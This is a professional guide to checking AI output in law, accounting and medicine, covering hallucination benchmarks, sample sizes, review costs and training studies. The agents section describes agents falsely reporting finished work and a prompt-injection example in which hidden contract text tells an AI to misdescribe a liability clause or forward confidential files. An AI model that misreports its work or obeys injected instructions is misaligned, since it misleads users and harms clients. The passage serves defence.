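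The best check is to look at the source document before the tool's answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and before the relevant court. A lawyer can usually check those details in a minute. An accountant would similarly confirm which edition of a standard the tool used and whether it applied in the client's financial year.

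Sometimes the tool hasn't read the document. A scanned PDF may contain only images of pages, with no text, or the upload may stop at a length limit. The model may still write a believable analysis based on the question and a file name such as "Q3 lease schedule.pdf". Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved court opinions, 19.9% of which had no usable text or no page numbers.

Before requesting an analysis, the user can check whether the tool has read the whole file by asking for a detail they already know from near the end, such as the last figure in the final table. If the answer is wrong, the analysis isn't worth requesting yet. A right answer shows only that the tool could read that part, so if the tool displays the number of pages it processed, the user should also compare that with the number in the file.

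### Mistaken premises and changing answers

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The wording of a question also affects which answer a model is likely to give. If an accountant asks why a client can deduct the full cost of a car this year, the model will most likely list reasons, even if the client can deduct only part of it. A federal judge quoted in Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* warned lawyers that AI "aims to please" and can misstate the law.

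*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that this is probably the most common bad outcome for people without a lawyer, since they often start from popular misconceptions about the law. The paper predicts this but doesn't measure it. The prediction also seems plausible for professionals working outside their own field, because they're less likely to notice a wrong premise.

Checking the citations may not help, because the tool can cite genuine deduction rules that don't apply to this car. The accountant should look up the premise separately and ask the tool a neutral question, such as "how much of this cost, if any, can the client deduct?" It also helps to start a new conversation, where the earlier wording can't influence the answer, and ask for the strongest case against the deduction.

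The same question can also get different answers on different days. A surveyor who asks twice whether a photograph shows subsidence may get a yes the first time and a no the second. Models usually choose among likely words partly at random, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion. The search results may also have changed, or the provider may have updated the model.

Repeating a question is therefore a test that takes little effort. If the answers conflict, the user shouldn't rely on either without other evidence. If they agree, that doesn't prove the answer is right. On one of Demir's questions, all six generative models, from five companies, picked the same wrong holding.

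A second model of a different kind can still help. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a decision model, which gives a probability for each option and writes no text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when the two models agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong citation does much more harm than an unnecessary look-up, as it usually does in court.

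### Unfamiliar cases

Models generally do better on material that resembles their training data. Questions about a rare disease, a small jurisdiction or a building made of unusual materials may get worse answers that look as polished as any other.

The size of this effect varies. Given only a case's citation, the strongest models in Demir's study picked its holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. They had evidently memorised a good deal of American case law. But when Demir removed case names and citations from the passages, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. That is reassuring about American case law, which is published in huge quantities, but it is little evidence of how well the models would handle planning law in Malta.

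Accuracy also depends on the type of input. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, models scored below 50% on tasks involving images in Google's factual accuracy test. A tool that handles a surveyor's written reports well may not do as well with photographs of a roof.

Before relying on a tool, the user should try it on a few awkward cases where they already know the answer. Famous cases are poor tests because the model may reproduce the answers from its training data. The trial should include whatever is odd about the client's situation, which the professional usually knows.

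### Agents

An agent's final report is generated text like any other. If someone asks an agent to check 40 citations and it stops after 25, it may still report that it verified all 40.

Liu and colleagues found that AI agents can leave work unfinished. They allowed each agent 30 steps per excerpt, and the GPT-5 agent hit that limit on 29.5% of excerpts. They examined errors this agent had missed and found that it had run out of steps in 36.7% of cases and failed in other ways, such as finishing before it had checked every citation, in another 30.6%. They didn't measure how often an agent falsely claimed to have finished.

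The user should check the record of what the agent did. If the agent reports verifying 40 citations, the log should show that it opened 40 documents. If it reports sending an email, the email should be in the sent folder. Asking the agent whether it finished only produces another unverified claim.

Agents can also act on instructions hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. A model receives the user's request and the document together as text, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any in the document. A supplier could add a line to a contract in white text on a white page, telling any AI to describe the liability clause as standard, and a chatbot might then give a misleading summary. An agent with email access might follow a hidden instruction to forward confidential files.

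Reading an AI tool's output won't reliably reveal that it followed instructions hidden in a document, because the output may look normal. Checking the document's extracted text will expose some hidden instructions, but limiting the damage they can do is more dependable. An agent that reads documents from strangers shouldn't also have free access to client files and outgoing email, and a person should approve every message, payment or deletion it makes.

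### Reading a published error rate

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that Google's model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's own page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 11% for that model and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

The test measures factual recall across fields that include law and health. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42% is about 4.6% of all questions. Voss may have mixed up the two models or reported a share of all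 questions, but a reader of the news story alone couldn't tell which.

The definition also changes how the models compare. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus has a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 48, which works out at roughly 65% right and 17% wrong, with the rest declined or partly answered, so the 50% rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Opus gives more right answers than Carbon but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. A user might reasonably prefer Opus if they check every answer and Carbon if they can't.

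| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Legal research queries with an incorrect or unsupported answer | 17% to 33%, depending on the product |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | Citations to cases that don't exist or don't match their reference | 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
| Demir, October 2026 | Wrong holdings chosen when the right one was missing | 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 67.1% for GPT-6 Luna, 81.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
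| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

The three newer tests covered general models, not commercial legal research products, so they don't update the 17% to 33% range. No row in the table gives the chance of an error in a lease summary. Artificial Analysis also runs a test closer to practice, in which agents carry out 120 private legal tasks. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Firms could use the same rule when they test tools themselves.

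### What lasts and what goes out of date

A professional who learned in 2023 that fluent writing is no sign of accuracy can still rely on that lesson. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. People often look for the wrong signs. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content quality. They may have missed hallucinations that were well written.

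A tool's account of its own reliability will probably remain weak evidence too. When a user asks "are you sure?", the same process that produced the first answer produces the second, as happened when Schwartz asked ChatGPT about "Varghese". Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can make people rely more on a tool's answers, whether those answers are correct or incorrect.

Decision models are a partial exception, because testers can compare their probabilities with results. In Demir's study, these models usually gave "none" a higher probability when a question had no right answer than when it had one. This held in 73% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. The probabilities can help a user decide what to read first, but Demir also cites a test in which one decision model's confidence could stay high even without any relevant information.

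Error rates go out of date much faster. In November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero on Artificial Analysis's recall test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54 on a version from which the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. The lowest hallucination rate on an Artificial Analysis page for the older version was 17%, compared with 4% now. But improvement isn't guaranteed. A lawyer who learned the mid-2024 figure for invented citations and then switched to GPT-5.1 would have expected about a fifth of the errors that Liu and colleagues found.

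Old lessons about AI can also make people too suspicious. In December 2026 a neuropsychologist said on French television that an AI answer had a strong chance of being false. Imperatrice (2026), in *Sur LCP, cette neuropsychologue nous explique*, objected that this ignored the question, the model and the tools it used. A user should attach those details, and the date, to any error rate. What a user knows about which file types a tool can read and which actions it can take without approval also goes out of date.

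### A minimum syllabus

A professional body could attach the following page to its competence rule. The table and the first three requirements should last for years, and the fourth requires members to look up whatever changes.

A member who relies on an AI tool for professional work should be able to do the following without the tool's help:

1. Explain why fluent wording, a working link and the tool's own assurance do not show that an answer is right.
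2. Pick out the failures in the table that could affect the task, and carry out the check for each.
3. Name an error that the tool could make and the member's usual check would miss.
4. Produce a note, updated within the last three months and after any known change of model, that states the tool's version, its sources and how current they are, the files it can read, what it can do without approval, and the latest error rate for a similar task. The note should say who measured the rate and what they counted, or that the member found none.
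5. Identify tasks for which the member could not check the output, and either get help from someone who can or not use the tool for them.

| Failure | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Invented source | Find it outside the tool and open it |
| Real source misreported or misquoted | Find the supporting passage and read what surrounds it |
| Relevant material left out | List what would change the decision, then search the original for it |
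| Wrong document retrieved | Confirm title, date, version and whether it applies |
| File not read, or only partly read | Ask for a known detail from near the end; compare page counts |
| Agreement with a mistaken premise | Verify the premise separately; ask a neutral question |
| Different answers to the same question | Ask again in a new conversation; settle conflicts from a source |
| Weaker results on unfamiliar cases | Try the tool on unusual cases with known answers |
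| Agent reports work it did not do | Inspect the log and the finished work |
| Agent follows hidden instructions | Limit its access; approve whatever it sends, pays or deletes |

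## How much of the output to check

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a subset of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to reread all the others. The American Bar Association's committee didn't say how big the subset should be. To work that out, a firm can sort its tasks by the harm an error would do, test the tool on a sample, set the level of checking, record the decision, and then repeat the test when the model or the task changes.

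Suppose a law firm uses an AI tool to summarise 1,000 leases for a client buying a chain of shopping centres. The firm worries that a summary might miss or misstate a tenant's right to end the lease early.

### Sort tasks by harm

For each task, the firm asks what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. In a comment on California's draft rules, Morris proposed that the amount of review depend on factors such as the task's importance, the system's autonomy, whether a lawyer can trace its sources, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight. A wrong date in an internal chronology takes ten minutes to fix, but the same error in a notice to end a lease could keep the client in the lease for another five years.

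The firm then roughly estimates the average loss per missed right. If one in 20 missed rights leads to a tenant leaving unexpectedly, and each departure loses the client $100,000 in rent, the average is $5,000. This estimate is a guess, but it is easier to challenge than a rating of "medium risk".

The remaining steps don't apply to some tasks. From January 2027, a California lawyer must verify every citation in a court filing, however well the tool did in tests. If nobody at the firm can recognise an error, as with the Vietnamese translation, the firm can't test the tool.

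### Test the tool on a sample

The firm picks 60 leases at random. A lawyer reads each one in full, compares it with the summary and finds no errors.

If the firm checks 60 leases and finds no errors, it can only rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to about 50 errors in 1,000 leases. A tool that gets 5% of leases wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

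The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three. If n results contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. To get the limit down to 1%, the firm would need to check 300 leases and find no errors. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the firm would need 460 leases.

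| Leases tested | Upper limit if no errors | Upper limit if one error | Errors possible in 1,000 leases, if none found in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 100 |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 50 |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1 |

The firm should choose the sample size before it starts, or it will be tempted to stop while the results look good. It also has to choose the leases at random. The first 60 in the folder might all come from one landlord's template, and testing the tool on 60 near-copies is not much better than testing it on one.

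The rule also assumes that the lawyer would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where "zero events detected" means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the lawyer catches only 70% of errors, 60 clean leases support a limit of about 7%, not 5%. It would be worth paying a second lawyer to read the test sample independently.

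Testing an AI tool on one kind of contract gives little evidence of how accurate it is on another. Suppose 50 of the 60 documents were leases and ten were loan agreements. If the check found no errors in the ten loan agreements, the error rate for loan agreements could still be as high as 26%. Even 3,000 leases with no errors wouldn't establish a limit on that rate. The right to end a lease usually has its own clause, while a lender's right to demand early repayment may depend on definitions 40 pages apart. Drug-safety researchers similarly calculate a separate limit for each age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

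### Errors left after checking

Let e be the tool's error rate and d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. The residual error rate, meaning the share of outputs still wrong after a human has checked them, is

e × (1 − d)

If a tool gets 10% of summaries wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, 5% of the summaries are still wrong. If a better tool gets 2% wrong and the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, 1.4% are still wrong. The client is better off with the better tool even though the reviewer does a worse job. But the error rate after review falls by a factor of only about 3.6, while the tool's own error rate falls by a factor of five.

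A better tool can also make the finished work worse if the reviewer becomes less careful. If a reviewer caught 90% of the first tool's errors, 1% of summaries would be wrong after review. If the same reviewer caught only 30% after the switch, the rate would rise to 1.4%. A firm that has measured only the tool's error rate can't tell whether this is happening. It also needs to estimate d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, which it can do by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

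### Why people miss rare errors

People seem to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, although the best evidence comes from searching images, not reading documents. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searched for targets such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag or one letter among others. The target appeared in about half the trials in one condition and typically in 2% to 5% in the other. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that making targets rare could by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Professional radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less prone to the effect than novices.

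The pooled results also suggest why. People's ability to tell a target from everything else hardly changed, but they wanted more evidence before saying they had found one. A lawyer who has approved 200 good summaries may similarly dismiss a strange sentence in the next one as clumsy wording. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

It's unclear how strong this effect is when people check AI output. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and someone checking summaries seldom finds out. These experiments also compare common targets with rare ones, whereas error rates of 10% and 2% are both fairly low. A fall in d from 50% to 30% is plausible, but nobody has measured it for lease summaries.

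Error rates this low occur in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries had hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

Reviewers' beliefs about a tool's error rate may also affect how much they check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), one AI model checked financial briefs drafted by another. About 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure, and the reviewing model could look up the true figures. When it was told the real error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model was following costs written into its prompt, so this isn't evidence about people. Still, a firm should be sure of the number before it announces that a tool is 97% accurate.

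*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed in image searches, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Adding a second reviewer has had mixed results. If two reviewers each catch 30% of errors independently, together they catch 51%, which would cut the 1.4% residual rate to about 1%. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of targets can make the same mistakes, and a second reviewer who misses the same errors as the first adds no protection.

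Planting extra targets worked better. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students searching for a T among Ls found more of the rare real targets when the session included extra ones with feedback. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets have to resemble the real ones, so planting fake citations in a lawyer's work probably won't make the lawyer better at noticing a missing clause.

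A check that doesn't depend on suspicion is safer. A reviewer who has to copy the break clause's number from every lease will open every lease, whether or not they expect a mistake.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

e × d × loss > cost of the check

With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, and a loss of $5,000 per error, checking a lease is worth up to $70, or 35 minutes of the reviewer's time at $120 an hour.

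The firm should apply the test to each extra piece of checking as well as to the whole check. Suppose that searching a lease for words such as "terminate" and "break" takes five minutes, costs $10 and catches 40% of errors. Reading the full lease takes 30 minutes, costs $60 and catches 70%. The full reading passes the test as a whole, because it prevents $70 of expected loss for $60. But the search alone prevents $40, so the full reading adds only $30 of benefit for another $50. The firm should stop at the search unless the average loss is above about $8,300.

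Checking usually has diminishing returns like these. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same share of the remaining errors. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten catches 86% and fifteen catches 95%.

In this model, a reviewer who stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile will let through the same rate of errors with a mediocre tool as with a good one, because they spend less time checking the good one. The better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its errors are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile at all. Making outputs easier to check, for example by linking each statement to its clause, does improve accuracy. The result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it does not hold under some others.

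In the model, overestimating the tool's reliability also loses more time than underestimating it. When finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, including the time someone later spends dealing with missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about seven. So a firm that knows only a range for e should use the top of it. On that basis, a full reading is worth up to $175 after 60 clean leases (5% × 70% × $5,000), but only up to $35 after 300, which is less than the $60 it costs.

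The loss in these calculations has to include the client's. A firm that counts only its own exposure will check too little, particularly on a fixed fee, where it keeps any time it saves. Under hourly billing, the client pays for the checking, since Opinion 512, as quoted by LawNext (2024), lets lawyers charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because penalties make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. That is true of some lawyers, but the growing number of court cases about AI errors suggests that others still don't expect to be caught. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts more pressure to skip checks as AI work gets cheaper and the experts who could verify it get more expensive.

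An average can also obscure a single serious error. If one of the 1,000 leases covers a department store that pays a third of the rent, a lawyer should read that lease in full, whatever the formula gives for the others.

### Set the level, record it and repeat

After 300 clean leases, the firm might run the five-minute search on the other 700 and read in full the department store's lease and any with handwritten amendments. It should also read a few of the others at random, as surveyors do with their dip samples. Small spot checks can reveal a large rise in errors, but they're poor at detecting a modest one. A random sample of 20 leases would include at least one error 88% of the time if the error rate had risen to 10%, but only 33% of the time if it had risen to 2%.

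How well a tool signals its doubtful outputs may matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's doubtful outputs were easier to identify.

The firm then writes down what it decided and why. For the leases, half a page would be enough:

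| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and task | Lease summariser, version of January 12; tenants' rights to end retail leases early |
| Estimated loss per error | $5,000 on average, mostly the client's |
| Test | 300 leases chosen at random from 1,000; two lawyers read each in full |
| Result | No errors; upper limit 1% at 95% confidence |
| Checking chosen | Word search on every remaining lease; full reading of unusual leases and a random 20 |
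| Reason | At a 1% error rate, the search prevents up to $20 of loss for $10, and a full reading adds only $15 for another $50 |
| When to stop and retest | Any error in the random 20, a new model version, or a new kind of document |

If the provider changes the model in March, the January result applies to a tool the firm no longer uses. Retesting takes much less work than the first test, because the firm already has correct answers for 300 leases. It can run those leases through the new version and read only the summaries that differ from the answers. The firm has no saved answers for a new kind of document, so it has to create them before it can test the tool the same way.

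### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is "often negligible" because the need to verify its output grows with the efficiency gain. Net value here means the efficiency gain minus the effort of verifying. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and supports it by arguing that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients.

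In an example from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an AI tool does legal research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours, and produces 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, which is possible for long opinions but seems slow for most. At eight minutes each, the check would take a little over three hours.

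The example also counts some work twice, because a lawyer who did the research by hand would have read the important cases too. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) similarly objects that lawyers verify everything anyway, and also that Yuvaraj has no timing data. A lawyer replying in the comments pointed out that textbooks and citation indexes at least lead to real cases, while proving that an invented case doesn't exist can take a long time. Only the extra checking should count against the AI, but a tool that invents cases can require a lot of it.

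*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work from 44 occupations, provides some rough timing data. According to Lijo, the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to a professional's work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, which is close to what Yuvaraj predicts.

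The result improves quickly with better models, however. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 months later. If experts could use that share of its drafts, and reviewing took as long as before, the average task would take about 231 minutes, a saving of 43%. Today's models are stronger still, but even a perfect, instant tool could make this work only 3.7 times faster, because the review would still take 109 minutes. These estimates assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft, which is optimistic.

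Some apparent time savings exist only because people checked too little. Lijo reworks an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those using GPT-4 finished in 30.9 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those working alone, but only 70.6% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 49 minutes.

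Yuvaraj's reason for the paradox doesn't fit the cost test well. A better tool has a lower error rate (e), so each check is worth less. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the loss per error would have to rise fivefold for a check to be worth as much as before. That loss might rise a little if people later in the process stop looking for mistakes, but a missed break right doesn't cost the client five times as much just because the tool has improved.

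The paradox is more convincing for small jobs. Suppose that summarising a lease by hand takes 45 minutes, including 30 minutes of reading. Summarising 1,000 leases by hand would take 750 hours. With the tool, it would take about 370 hours to have two lawyers read each of the 300 test leases, search the other 700 and read 20 of those in full. A firm with 200 leases can't collect 300 clean results, so it has to keep reading every lease to meet the same 1% limit, and saves only the writing time. If the provider updates the model every few months, a small firm may never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

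Yuvaraj also argues from professional duty that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" anything an AI model produces. If that were the rule, the cost test would be irrelevant, and the firm would have to read all 1,000 leases. Opinion 512 rejects that rule for this kind of work in its contract example. For a brief in a California court, the duty to verify every citation will apply however long that takes, so a lawyer can save time only on the drafting.

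## Whether training changes how people rely on AI

The calculations about checking depend on d, the share of a tool's errors that the reviewer catches. Professional bodies mostly hope to raise d through training. The surveyors' standard requires training every year, and the American Medical Association recommends it.

There is little evidence that training improves how people rely on AI. Few experiments have compared how much wrong AI advice trained and untrained people accept. In those that have, a general explanation of how AI works did little good and may have done some harm. A warning helped in one set of experiments but not in another, probably because only some of the participants could recognise an error when they looked for it.

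### How to measure a change in reliance

Reliance is appropriate when a user accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Out of 100 pieces of advice, this user accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so their reliance is appropriate in 80% of cases.

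Suppose the user then takes a course that only makes them suspicious, and afterwards accepts 75% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice. Over-reliance has fallen by a quarter, so the course would look successful in a report. But appropriate reliance has dropped to 71%, because the user rejects 12 more correct answers and only 3 more wrong ones.

A better course would improve discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. If the user still accepts 90% of correct advice but only 45% of wrong advice, appropriate reliance rises to 83%.

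Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, gives each of these effects its own number. Discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime", and unrelated to the d above):

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The other number, the criterion, is the negative of the average of the same two z values. It rises as a person becomes more reluctant to accept any advice.

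| User | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Appropriate reliance | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 80% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| More suspicious | 75% | 45% | 71% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Better at discriminating | 90% | 45% | 83% | 1.41 | −0.58 |

The suspicious user's criterion for accepting advice has become much stricter, but their d′, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, has also fallen slightly. If d′ had stayed the same, a user who accepted 45% of wrong advice would still accept about 82% of correct advice, and appropriate reliance would be 76%.

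Appropriate reliance can be misleading as the only measure. Someone who accepted everything this tool produced without reading it would also score 80%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment with AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Showing people more about the advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they accepted more of it. They were no better at telling when it was wrong, and would have scored 75% by accepting all of it.

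In the example, suspicion is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A lawyer who rejects a genuine citation may lose ten minutes in a database, while one who accepts a fake may face a sanction, so some training that scores badly on appropriate reliance could be good for clients. The threshold is higher for a more accurate tool. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than 49 times as much harm. Several experiments plant errors in half of the advice, which makes suspicion look much less harmful than it would be with a good tool.

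The starting figures in the example are realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They didn't always act on their disagreement. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from wrong advice "and to act upon that discrimination".

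Some apparent over-reliance is ordinary human error. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether tutors had praised students well. On the items that the AI got wrong, people who saw its label gave the wrong answer 66% to 76% of the time, depending on their experience. But people who saw no AI label also got more than half of these items wrong. Without that comparison, all of the mistakes would have been attributed to the AI.

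### Trained doctors can still be misled

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration.

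Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The scoring scheme in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

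Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

These averages understate the harm on the cases with errors, because the second group's score includes three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group must have scored about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points lower than the other group.

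The trial doesn't show that training fails, because both groups had been trained. Untrained doctors given the same planted errors might also have scored 62%, or they might have scored 45%. Measuring the effect of training would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either clean or flawed advice. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. The flawed advice had errors in half the cases, a far higher rate than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool.

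The trial does show that 20 hours of training left these doctors open to being misled. That is a lot of training by the standards of the rules compared earlier, most of which set no minimum. A hospital therefore can't take a certificate from such a course as evidence that a doctor will catch the tool's mistakes. Trained doctors also had room to do better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 72 trained doctors, in which on-screen cues about the AI's reliability raised scores by 7.6 points.

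A companion trial seems at first to be much more favorable to training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 60 doctors in Pakistan, all with AI training, 58 of whom finished. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time per case. In an earlier trial of 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model made almost no difference. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

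The larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to the training. Doctors without AI scored 43% in the Pakistan trial and 74% in the other, so the trials differed in more than training, and the doctors in Pakistan had far more room to improve. The companion trial compares trained doctors with and without a model. Like the trial with planted errors, it has no untrained group.

The results do suggest under-reliance. The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Those doctors must have ignored, overruled or never asked for a good deal of correct advice, even though their course covered the model's strengths as well as its limits.

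Medical students seem to have trouble telling whether AI has helped or hurt their diagnoses. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than the other students did, so students felt the influence whether it helped or hurt them. This study had no untrained group either.

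### Explaining how AI works

Many introductory courses explain what a language model is, list its limitations and give some tips. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written version of such a course on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its risks and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could use or reject. Four of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

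Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the full text also nearly doubled the share of correct answers that pupils rejected, from 19% to 37%, a statistically significant difference. It made pupils more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of that ability, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4.

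The experiment is too small to settle much, since its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. The text took only about four minutes to read. The design also penalized rejecting a correct answer unusually heavily, because pupils who did so had to choose from a list that no longer included it. A lawyer who doubts a correct citation can look it up and still use it.

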